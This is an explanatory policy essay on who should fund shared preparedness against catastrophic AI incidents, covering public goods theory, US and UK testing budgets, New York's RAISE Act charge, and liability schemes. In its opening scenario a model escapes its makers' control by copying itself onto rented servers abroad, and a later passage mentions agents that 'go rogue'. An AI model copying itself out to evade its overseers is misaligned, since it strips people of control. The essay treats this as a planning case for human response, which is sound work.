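# Who should pay for shared preparedness against catastrophic AI incidents, and whether payers should get a say

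## What is shared preparedness, and why do markets provide too little of it?

Shared preparedness is standing capacity to detect, assess and respond to serious AI incidents that serves many parties rather than a single company. Fire brigades and disease-surveillance networks do comparable work for other hazards. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) define an AI catastrophe as one that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. They describe two ways this could happen: somebody uses AI to build a weapon of mass destruction, or a system escapes its makers' control. In either case, many parties would need help at once, and somebody has to pay for the capacity to provide it in advance.

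The capacity has five main parts:

- Evaluation capacity, meaning the staff, methods, computing power and model access that testers need to check AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour.
- Incident reporting, the channels through which companies warn authorities and each other. California's law gives large developers 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's gives them 72 hours for safety incidents, according to Zhang and colleagues.
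- Response teams with the skill and the legal authority to trace, contain and shut down a system.
- Exercises, in which the people who would handle an emergency rehearse it.
- Reserves of money, computing power and equipment.

Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) discovers one night that an unreleased model has copied itself onto rented servers abroad. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use a similar scenario to ask who would detect the escape, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers could stop it. With all five parts in place, the developer files a report and the reporting office alerts other developers and the cloud companies. A public testing institute that examined the model a month earlier can tell everyone how good it is at breaking into computers.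 The response team traces the servers and orders the hosts to cut them off. The hosts' night staff know what to do because they rehearsed it in the spring. Reserve computing power lets investigators study the model for weeks without first finding funding.

The same night involves two other kinds of spending that are easy to confuse with shared preparedness. The developer had paid for locks on its own model, which is a company's own safety work, and a hospital whose records the model corrupted may later claim its losses, which is compensation. A company can spend heavily on its own safety without contributing to the response team, and a court can compensate every victim in full without putting engineers on call for the next incident. Although the categories sometimes overlap, as when the developer's private monitoring raised the first alarm, charging for shared preparedness needs its own justification.

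That bill raises three separate questions that people often treat as one: who pays, how much each payer owes, and who decides how the capacity is run. For example, taxpayers could fund a testing institute with a board dominated by developers, or developers could fund one without having any say over its budget, appointments or test priorities.

### Public goods, club goods and free riding

A public good serves everyone, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less of it for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts public goods with club goods, such as satellite networks and academic journals. Use doesn't deplete club goods either, but their owners can exclude people who don't pay.

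Shared preparedness is a mix of public goods and club goods, with some ordinary private goods. A published test method is a public good, and a feed of incident warnings for subscribers is a club good. Engineers' time is neither, since a team working on one emergency cannot take on a second the same night. Blomquist and colleagues make the same point about computing power and specialist talent in AI safety generally. Members can finance a club through subscriptions without any law, but the threat of exclusion is weak in the emergencies the club exists for. If a subscribers' response team stops an escaped model, non-subscribers are safe too, and if the team refuses to help a non-subscriber, the model remains a danger to subscribers.

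A company can free ride on shared preparedness, benefiting from the protection while others pay for it. A separate problem is the externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms fall on third parties. Externalities are a reason to charge whoever creates the danger, while free riding is a reason to make contributions compulsory but doesn't settle who should contribute.

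Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies this reasoning to readiness. The safety policies that frontier developers publish concentrate on preventive measures, such as tests before release, limits on use and conditions for halting deployment. They contain little about how developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments would act together if prevention failed. Mengesha considers the gap structural because the benefits of resilience are spread thinly over many people, while the burden falls on the few who must slow development, narrow a product's release or pay for standby capacity. Developers also profit more from moving fast and gaining market share. They benefit from staying vague, too, since a published trigger for action limits their managers' options in dealing with regulators and rivals. Finally, readiness needs steady funding.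 Without it, live monitoring decays into periodic check-ins that warn nobody in time, which makes further spending look even less worthwhile.

Mengesha proposes a public registry where each party files its "if-then" plans for a set of scenarios, so that the others can see the gaps beforehand. The argument is theoretical and has a known exception. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a state may gain so much from a public good that it pays for it whatever others do. A very large developer might be in the same position if one rival's disaster would halt the whole industry.

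The limited evidence on supply is consistent with Mengesha's account but does not prove it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found evident gaps in emergency response and cross-border exercises. A young field would show such gaps even if nobody were free riding. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked incident and information sharing second in importance among their security priorities and response playbooks third in cost-effectiveness. The paper calls for public investment in security measures that single companies cannot justify commercially. Some of its authors disclose that they work for a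 firm that sells AI security testing, though the paper's diagnosis matches what the theory predicts.

### Sum, best effort and weakest effort

How serious free riding is depends on how separate efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases in 1983, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied them to computer systems, using a city's walls as an illustration. Protection may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, as when a wall's strength comes from its builders' combined work. It may depend on the single best effort, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters. Or it may depend on the weakest effort, as when a city has one wall that is only as good as its lowest point.

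In the model, party *i* pays a cost *c* for each unit of its effort *x* and gains a value *v* if the system holds. Its expected payoff is *P*(*F*)·*v* − *c*·*x*, where *P*(*F*) is the probability that the system holds and *F* is the sum, maximum or minimum of all parties' efforts. Each party stops adding effort when another unit would cost it more than it would gain, ignoring the benefit to everyone else.

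To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose ten identical parties each value success at 1 and pay 0.1 per unit of effort, and the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as *F* grows. If efforts add up, the parties stop contributing once the chance of failure falls to 10%, although 1% would be best for them jointly. With twenty parties, the joint optimum is 0.5%, but voluntary effort still stops at 10%. The best-effort case gives the same figures, with one party doing all the work. In the weakest-effort case there is no gap. Any party that does less lowers everyone's protection, so each has reason to match the rest, and 10% is also the joint optimum because all ten must now pay. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same ordering among real people, with free riding lowest for weakest-effort goods and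 highest for best-effort ones.

Surge staff are the extra people whom responders call in during an emergency. Their total value is roughly the sum of what each contributor provides, because an hour of a good engineer's time helps about equally whoever lends the engineer. Contributors anywhere can therefore pay into a common pool, and its managers should buy skilled hours from whoever supplies them most cheaply. For this kind of preparedness, voluntary giving also falls further short of what is needed with every new beneficiary.

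Test methods look more like a best-effort good. One reliable test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen serves every country, and ten mediocre tests cannot replace it. The money should go to a few strong teams, even if they are abroad, and perhaps to one rival team to catch mistakes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives another reason to expect too little of this work, because safety research has large upfront costs and competitors benefit from its results. The paper suggests that requiring AI companies to buy insurance through a mutual, an insurer they own, would in effect force them into a joint research venture. Insurers would still have no reason to fund speculative techniques with no bearing on their customers' existing products.

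Containment depends on the weakest effort. If nine cloud companies lock out an escaped model and the tenth does not, the model can still run on the tenth. The reassuring result for identical parties does not apply here, because the parties differ. Varian shows that protection then falls to the level chosen by the party with the least to gain relative to its costs, and that it gets worse as more parties join. Funding therefore has to reach the party doing the least, which may be a small hosting firm or a poor country that did nothing to create the danger. Money alone may not be enough. In Varian's model of this case, making parties pay for any failure regardless of fault does not in general produce the right level of effort, while a required standard of care can. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that existing methods could have prevented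 many recent AI incidents, which suggests that the slowest parties' failure to adopt known methods is often a bigger problem than a lack of new ones.

A response can also fail because one part is missing. In a pilot exercise, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities against a set of crisis scenarios. In some loss-of-control scenarios, they found no substitute for 12 of the 13, so lacking any one of those 12 would make the response fail. They treat these numbers as tentative because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. If the pattern holds, a fund that pays generously for testing and nothing for shutdown powers could add very little safety.

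### Cooperation when nobody knows how much is enough

People might be less likely to free ride if everyone knows that falling short means disaster, since everyone then has a reason to pay. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to buy chips for a common pool, ten of them at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool earned each member €0.05, but if the pool ended below a threshold, every member lost €15. Members announced non-binding pledges before contributing.

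Eight of the ten groups reached the threshold when it was known to be 150 chips. All ten reached it when the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. But when the threshold itself could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine groups contributed so little that the loss was certain, and the tenth still faced a 93% chance of it. The average pool fell from 151 chips to 77. These experiments support the claim that cooperation collapses when a threshold's location is uncertain, but not when its consequences are, though Mengesha cites this line of work for both.

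Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then asked how much uncertainty is too much. Consider a player who thinks of holding back one expensive chip while the others give enough to be safe. The player saves €1 and forgoes €0.05, a gain of €0.95. The missing chip raises the chance of losing €15 by one divided by the width of the threshold range. Giving is worthwhile only if 15 divided by the width is at least 0.95, so only if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips. The results, from 500 students, broke close to that line:

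| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 condition had at least a 30% chance of escaping. The results for the fixed threshold and for the widest range match the 2012 figures, so they probably come from the same sessions and should not count as a replication.

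Later experiments show that uncertainty about the threshold does not always make contributions collapse. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played a ten-round game in groups of six. With a known threshold of $120, 90% of groups gave enough to meet it. When the threshold could lie anywhere from $0 to $240, 30% of groups gave that much, though average giving fell only from $119 to $101. A mid-game warning that narrowed the range to between $108 and $132 restored contributions, but a vaguer warning did not. Hurlstone, White and Newell also ran a larger experiment with 750 people, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. Uncertainty made no significant difference to giving when the average threshold required half of the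 players' money, but it reduced giving when the threshold required three quarters.

Barrett and Dannenberg did not tell the students in the 2012 experiment that it was about climate, and they argue that its results apply to any dangerous threshold. AI preparedness shares one important feature with their game, which is that nobody knows how many testers, response engineers or spare servers would be enough. But the students had equal funds, unlike developers and states, and none had enough to rescue the group alone. Half a response team can also limit some of the damage, whereas a pool of 77 chips prevented none of the students' losses. The experiment may therefore indicate the direction of the effect for AI preparedness, but probably not its size.

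When the threshold was uncertain, the most common contribution in the 2012 experiment, made by 36% of players, was exactly ten chips, the number available at the cheap price. This detail may apply to AI better than the experiment's main result. The AI counterpart would be companies that readily share templates and sign statements but don't fund standby staff or reserve computing power. For such cases, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement that does not rely on fear of the threshold, and cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The nearest equivalents for AI preparedness are a levy (a compulsory charge set by law) and a rule that makes contribution a condition of selling in a market.

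## Who pays for AI preparedness now, and how large is the gap?

On January 1, 2027, New York will begin charging the largest frontier developers for the work of a new state office and will bar any that do not pay from operating in the state. In Washington and London, taxpayers supply most of the money for AI preparedness, and companies' contributions are voluntary.

### Money from taxpayers

The main US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that examines advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that has estimated the cost of CAISI's work, puts CAISI's budget for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the other $5 million was half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally finances upgrades to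 federal agencies' computer systems.

CAISI's budget looks healthier than it is because part of it is a loan. Since February 2024, the fund's managers have required agencies to repay at least half of any new investment, and since May 2025 they have given priority to full repayment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). If similar terms apply to CAISI, it will have to repay some of its 2026 income from later budgets. In June, Representative Zoe Lofgren offered an amendment on reimbursing loans but withdrew it, according to the House Science Committee's record.

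The loan also ran only through fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. Congress has not agreed a budget for 2027, and a stopgap law funds the government until December 11, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Stopgaps usually continue the previous year's appropriations, so CAISI probably now has about $10 million a year. A November Associated Press story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, gives that figure and uses the centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

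Politicians of both parties have tried to raise the amount. The White House asked for $27 million for 2027, though officials drew up that request before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how good models had become at hacking. In June the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this to a House rule that bars such a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million at the time.

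The $100 million figure has since returned in a bill that Obernolte co-wrote. According to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the Russian business daily Vedomosti, the bill would give the centre that sum each year from 2027 to 2029, and House Republicans hope to pass it before Democrats take over the chamber on January 3. Even if it passes, the centre may not get the money. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must still appropriate the funds, so the centre's budget could be $10 million even with $100 million authorised.

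Obernolte conceded in June that nobody could yet know how much money the centre needs. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups of students stopped paying when they were similarly unsure how much was needed, but Congress, unlike the students, can fund the whole amount alone.

More money would not remove CAISI's other constraints. Transformer reports that the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June. By October the White House was planning to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A hospital or a cloud company cannot act on a test result it never sees, so a larger budget might improve the government's readiness without doing much for everyone else's.

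Britain spends far more. Transformer reports that the UK AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, counting the loan, and the Associated Press puts its funding at about eight times the $10 million appropriation. Both ratios imply an annual budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. In October 2026 the government promised the institute a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Press accounts do not give a period for the new money, so it cannot simply be added to the annual figure.

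The same Budget also funded work beyond testing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology trade association techUK, counts more than £415 million for AI security in all, including £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in the country's networks. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports £40 million to set up a National Agentic Security Unit, which is closer to the response team described earlier. The unit will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, go rogue.

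The US government has no obvious equivalent. In October President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence. Its members have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. They will also review how the government learns of breaches and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen federal response "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. The article mentions no budget, and the phrase "existing authorities" suggests a review of what agencies already have, more than a new service with its own staff.

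Counting only money labelled "AI" understates what would be available in an emergency. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps hospitals, utilities and local governments withstand attacks of every kind. Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for it in 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That is nearly 180 times CAISI's 2026 budget. But general capacity is of limited use without knowledge of the models involved, and IFP points out that CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

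### New York's charge on developers

Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* instead charges "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, counting their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must file a disclosure statement with the state, renew it every two years, and pay its share of the charge. A company that neither files nor pays may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.

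The Department of Financial Services will charge the companies "in pro rata shares" for the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act. A new unit, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), will do most of that work. Its staff will run the channel for incident reports, review developers' submissions, receive summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments (every three months unless they agree on another schedule), write rules, and publish an annual report starting in 2028.

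The charge pays for incident reporting and little else. The Act does not require DIGIT to test models, hold exercises, keep reserves or respond to emergencies. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. Taxpayers fund those agencies, and section 1428 does not give the agencies any money from the charge for responding.

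It is a little unclear which costs count as administration. WRFA, a radio station in New York State, reports that the governor involved the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services in implementing the law. The division's hours on that work might count as an indirect cost of administration, but its costs in an actual AI emergency almost certainly would not.

The Act sets no amount or ceiling and does not define "pro rata", which could mean equal shares or shares in proportion to revenue or some other measure. News reports of the registration scheme give no figure either. But because the state may recover only its administrative costs, the sums are likely to be small for companies of this size. If the work cost $5 million a year and ten developers registered, equal shares would be $500,000 each, or 0.1% of the revenue that brings a company within the rule.

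Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but do not pay, so the large companies cover the cost of handling their rivals' reports. Members of the public can also file reports, which the large companies also pay to handle. The Act does not apply to accredited universities doing academic research.

After a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file a statement or correct a false one, and can levy an amount equal to any unpaid assessment. The daily fine is very small for a company earning $500 million. Losing the right to operate in New York would be much more serious than either penalty, but the state has yet to show how it would enforce the ban. A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers (2026), a payments industry news site.

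A developer cannot withdraw from this charge as it could from a pledge, but Congress could weaken it. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas that include incident reporting. If that bar applied to New York's rules, the state would have less administration to charge for. Trahan has since outlined a version that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports, but the text of that version has not appeared.

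### What companies and donors give voluntarily

The largest recent contribution from industry is in model credits and access rather than cash. OpenAI and Anthropic are offering Britain's biosecurity initiative up to £200 million of these, according to techUK. The offer probably costs the companies less than its face value, since they set the price of the credits and can supply some of them from computing power they already have. Researchers may also use less than the full amount. But for a laboratory that needs the newest models, access may be worth more than the same sum in money.

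Public testing also depends on voluntary contributions from developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the UK institute cannot compel developers to hand over their models and relies on their goodwill. The paper adds that the institute's access to models before release has come under threat. British taxpayers could therefore end up funding an institute that has no new models to test. In the United States, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release.

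Companies have also pooled some money through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers. In October 2023 it announced an AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. The fund gives grants to outside researchers, many of them working on ways to test models. The initial commitment roughly equals one year of CAISI's appropriation, and such grants end when the project does.

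The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, made a much larger promise in October 2025, when it committed $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience. It set no deadline and did not say how much would go to each, so the amount for preparedness is unknown. Most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so an AI disaster that ruined the company would also shrink the foundation's funds when they were most needed.

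Donors have put money into testing in New York as well. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review the safety frameworks that developers submit. The state announced it in January 2026 with $55 million in "donations and capital", according to The Paypers, which does not name the donors or say how much was donations and how much was capital. The donors' identity matters because the centre will assess AI companies. The split matters too, because capital normally goes to buildings and equipment, while a testing centre's main continuing cost is staff.

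IFP also wants CAISI to have access to private money. It supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could pay for fellowships and joint projects with CAISI's parent agency. IFP still wants Congress to fund the core work, which would limit CAISI's dependence on the companies it tests.

| Payer | Recipient | Amount | What could end or reduce it |
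|---|---|---|---|
| US taxpayers | CAISI | About $15m in fiscal 2026, a third of it borrowed; probably about $10m a year now | Congress's yearly decision; repayment of the loan |
| UK taxpayers | AI Security Institute | Roughly $80m–$90m a year, plus £120m over an unstated period | A later budget |
| UK taxpayers | National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | A later budget |
| Large frontier developers | New York State, mainly DIGIT | Cost of administering the RAISE Act; no figure in the law | Repeal, or a federal law that overrides it |
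| OpenAI and Anthropic | UK biosecurity initiative | Up to £200m in credits and access | The companies' decision, within any contract |
| Developers and philanthropies | AI Safety Fund | More than $10m at launch | Donors choosing not to renew |
| OpenAI Foundation | Health research and AI resilience | $25bn pledged, with no split or deadline | The board's priorities; a fall in OpenAI's value |
| Donors and providers of capital | Binghamton centre | $55m | No new gifts once the money runs out |

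The amounts cannot be added up, because some are annual, some are one-off and some are only promises. Most of the AI-specific money goes to testing and research. Britain's £40 million unit is the only item in the table that exists mainly to respond to incidents, and none of the listed sums is set aside for exercises. If Mengesha and colleagues are right that one missing capability can make a whole response fail, this imbalance may matter as much as the total amount of money.

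### How much would be enough?

IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asks of it. Its researchers grouped those tasks, estimated the staff for each, and checked the numbers with people at leading testing organisations. They priced a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employment. The tasks come to $52 million:

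- $24.6 million to develop tests and standards.
- $13.7 million to run the tests and monitor AI progress at home and abroad.
- $10.2 million to share findings, work with industry and represent the country in international standards bodies.
- $3.5 million to bring AI experts into government.

Managers, support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing power account for the other $32 million. Computing power is only about $6 million of this, because IFP sets it at 8% of staff and overhead costs. That share could be too low if thorough testing comes to require running large numbers of agents for days at a time.

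IFP also prices a limited centre at $26 million, which could run basic tests but could not add AI incident response to industry standards. The White House's $27 million request would pay for roughly this version. Funding for the full version falls short by $69 million a year, or $74 million if the 2026 loan is not counted as income.

The government could cover that amount without a new tax or levy. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, received $1.85 billion in the last budget, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more. IFP says that about 70% of the agency's $1.1 billion research account is flexible. Closing the gap would take around 9% of that flexible money, leaving less for whatever it now supports.

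IFP's $84 million estimate is close to the UK institute's budget, but IFP checked the estimate against the institute's staffing, so the two figures are not fully independent. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its testing centre if it devoted the same fraction of public spending to it as Britain does. Neither figure shows how much testing is enough.

The estimate is also both too broad and too narrow as a measure of preparedness. It includes promoting American standards abroad and studying foreign competitors, which would do little to help if a model escaped. It covers help in setting up a centre where banks, utilities and others could share warnings of AI-enabled attacks, but not a team to trace and shut down a runaway system.

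In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from what people will pay to avoid dying. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than the US produces per person in a year. Spread over two decades, it is $5,000 a year, or more than 5% of annual output per person.

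Such a payment makes sense only if it removes the whole 1% risk, so Jones builds a model in which money may remove only part of it. In simplified form, society divides its output between consumption *c* and mitigation *x*, and the chance of catastrophe δ(*x*) falls as *x* rises. The best level of spending satisfies

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) · β*V*

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less. On the right, −δ′(*x*) is the reduction in risk that the dollar buys, *V* is the value of life after the danger has passed, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. The answer depends on the size of the risk, the share of it that money can remove, how quickly returns diminish, and how much people value survival. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified under a wide range of assumptions, even if people today place no value on future generations.

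For the United States, 1% of GDP is about $300 billion, more than 3,500 times IFP's figure. The two figures measure different things, so they do not conflict. IFP adds up the cost of staffing one office for a fixed list of tasks, without estimating how much safer anyone would be. Jones estimates how much a whole society should be willing to spend on reducing an existential risk by any effective means, including companies' work on their own models. Subtracting current budgets from $300 billion would therefore not give the gap in shared preparedness.

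Jones's method can still be applied to IFP's number. At $10 million a life, a centre costing $84 million a year is worth funding if it prevents an average of nine deaths a year, counting a small chance of averting a very large disaster. That threshold is easy to meet if developers or governments act on the test results. If the results don't change what they do, the right amount to spend on the centre under the same model is zero, however great the danger.

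## Should those who create the risk pay?

A company that trains a frontier model chooses to expose other people to danger. Its owners keep much of the profit, while hospitals, utilities and bystanders share the losses if things go badly. It therefore seems fair for the company to fund the preparedness its activity makes necessary. Frazier (2024), in *Building an AI Superfund*, adds that developers could hold back a model that is likely to help cyberattackers, and that they should bear some of the cost of what follows if they release it anyway.

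Charging companies for readiness requires less proof than charging them for damage. A victim who sues must usually show that a particular company caused a particular loss, while a readiness levy requires showing only that the company adds to the danger, as a driver who has never crashed still adds to the need for ambulances. Deciding how much each company should fairly pay is harder. Some models do harm only because a criminal misuses them, and people can reasonably disagree about how to split responsibility among the criminal, the developer and the company that hosted the model.

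### Charges that change behaviour

Economists reach a similar rule without relying on blame. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Arthur Pigou proposed taxing activities that harm outsiders. In the standard version, the tax equals the harm, so those taxed weigh other people's losses as their own. Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) favours placing the cost on the party who can avoid the accident most cheaply. Ronald Coase had already pointed out that victims can sometimes avoid harm at less expense than those who cause it. But victims such as hospitals cannot retrain a frontier model, so for most catastrophic risks the cheapest avoider is probably the developer. For an escaped model already running on rented servers, it may be the cloud company.

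Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $2 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The measure prevents $5 billion a year in expected harm to society, more than twice its cost. But if the developer has only $800 billion to lose, its own expected loss falls by just $0.8 billion a year, so it won't adopt the measure if it considers only money.

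Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the general form. Let *x* be spending on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *L* the loss it causes and *y* the injurer's assets. Society wants the level of care that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *L*

but an injurer who must pay for all harm, and who is neutral about risk, minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *y*

When an injurer's assets are smaller than the loss it could cause, it takes too little care. It may also take up activities it should avoid. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

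The measure costs $1.2 billion a year more than the developer gains from it, so a charge can correct the developer's choice if adopting the measure lowers the charge by more than that amount. A charge equal to all the expected harm that the developer could not pay for would fall by $4.2 billion. A flat levy raises money but doesn't change the decision, because it stays the same whatever the developer does.

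These amounts are far larger than the cost of preparedness. If five developers split IFP's $84 million estimate for a full US testing centre equally, each would owe about $17 million a year. Even if the government waived a developer's share as a reward for adopting the measure, the saving would be about one-seventieth of the $1.2 billion needed. A levy that only recovers the cost of preparedness is therefore too small to also correct developers' incentives, as Pigou intended. A charge large enough to do that would raise much more than the response teams need, and its revenue would shrink as companies became safer, even though the teams would still need their salaries.

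### What liability can and cannot do

Lawsuits are the usual way of making those who cause harm pay, and several groups want to strengthen them for AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a model bill for US states called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It would make frontier developers strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for catastrophic harm even if they had been careful. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), gives the threshold as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

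Shavell shows that a negligence rule, under which only careless injurers pay, can give a company that cannot pay in full a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. Suppose the yearly chance of the $5 trillion catastrophe is 0.3% without the safety measure and 0.2% with it. Under strict liability, the measure cuts the developer's expected payment from $2.4 billion to $1.6 billion, a saving of $0.8 billion, which does not justify spending $2 billion. Under negligence, if courts treat the measure as the required standard of care, it cuts the expected payment from $2.4 billion to nothing, so the developer adopts it.

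That result depends on courts being able to tell who was careful. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI laboratories disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to verify safety claims or establish liability. The Future of Life Institute concludes that victims should not have to prove fault. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the standard for companies that build and release these models. Another weakness of negligence is that a careful developer pays nothing for the remaining danger, so it has too little reason to ask whether it should build the model at all.

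Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules:

- whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk;
- whether those who cause harm could pay for it;
- whether they might escape being sued;
- what each system costs to administer.

Frontier developers know more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability. But developers could not pay for a catastrophe, and some harms are difficult to trace to them, which favours regulation. Shavell concludes that society should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. AI catastrophes seem well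 suited to this combined approach, since each tool is weak where the other is stronger.

Liability still cannot fund a standing response team, because damages belong to the victims and arrive only after an incident, often years later. The team has to train and draw salaries even if there is never an incident to produce damages. A severe enough incident may also bankrupt the company that owes the money.

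Fear of lawsuits could in principle lead developers to fund a response team voluntarily, because a good team would reduce the damages they might owe. But the limit on what they can lose weakens this motive even more than the motive for prevention. Suppose a team could hold the losses from the same catastrophe to $2 trillion instead of $5 trillion. If the catastrophe has a 0.3% chance of happening each year, the team would be worth $9 billion a year to society. It would be worth nothing to a developer with $800 billion, because either loss would wipe the company out, whereas preventing the catastrophe would save the company.

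### Pooled liability, a superfund and catastrophe bonds

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes making frontier AI developers liable for each other's catastrophes. The developer that causes a catastrophe would pay first. If it ran out of money, the other frontier developers would cover the rest, each in proportion to its riskiness. Friedman models the scheme on the state guaranty associations through which American insurers cover the claims of an insurer that fails.

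The scheme funds compensation and is meant to create incentives. It raises no money in advance for preparedness, but Friedman expects companies to respond by sharing safety tools, agreeing on audits and perhaps setting up a mutual insurer. If they did, some of that spending would count as shared preparedness. A specific antitrust exemption could protect such agreements.

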